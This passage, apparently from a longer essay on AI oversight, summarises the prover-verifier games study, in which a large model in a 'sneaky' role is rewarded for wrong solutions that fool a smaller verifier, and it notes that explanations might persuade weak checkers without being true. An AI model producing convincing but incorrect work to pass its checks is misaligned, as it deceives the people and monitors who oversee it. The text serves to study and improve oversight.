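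Developers can train the stronger system to produce work that is easier to judge, instead of improving the judge's position. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

The researchers trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They repeatedly retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution so that it learned to recognize the newest deceptive ones. Over successive rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

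People with little time to check the solutions also found the helpful ones easier to judge, although the training had used only the small model as a reader. Rewarding the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

The prover trained for the verifier wrote readable solutions but improved about half as much as one trained only for correctness. Developers might accept the smaller improvement where people have to check each answer, or they might have a separate model rewrite the stronger model's solutions. But a rewritten solution could hide the original's mistakes, so the checker would have to judge the version that people will use.

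Kirchner and colleagues could train the verifier because they had the correct answer to every problem. Nobody has such an answer for an opening move that AlphaZero prefers, so a verifier could learn only from wins and losses or from another engine's estimates. It might reward explanations that convince a weak player, whether or not they describe why the move is good.
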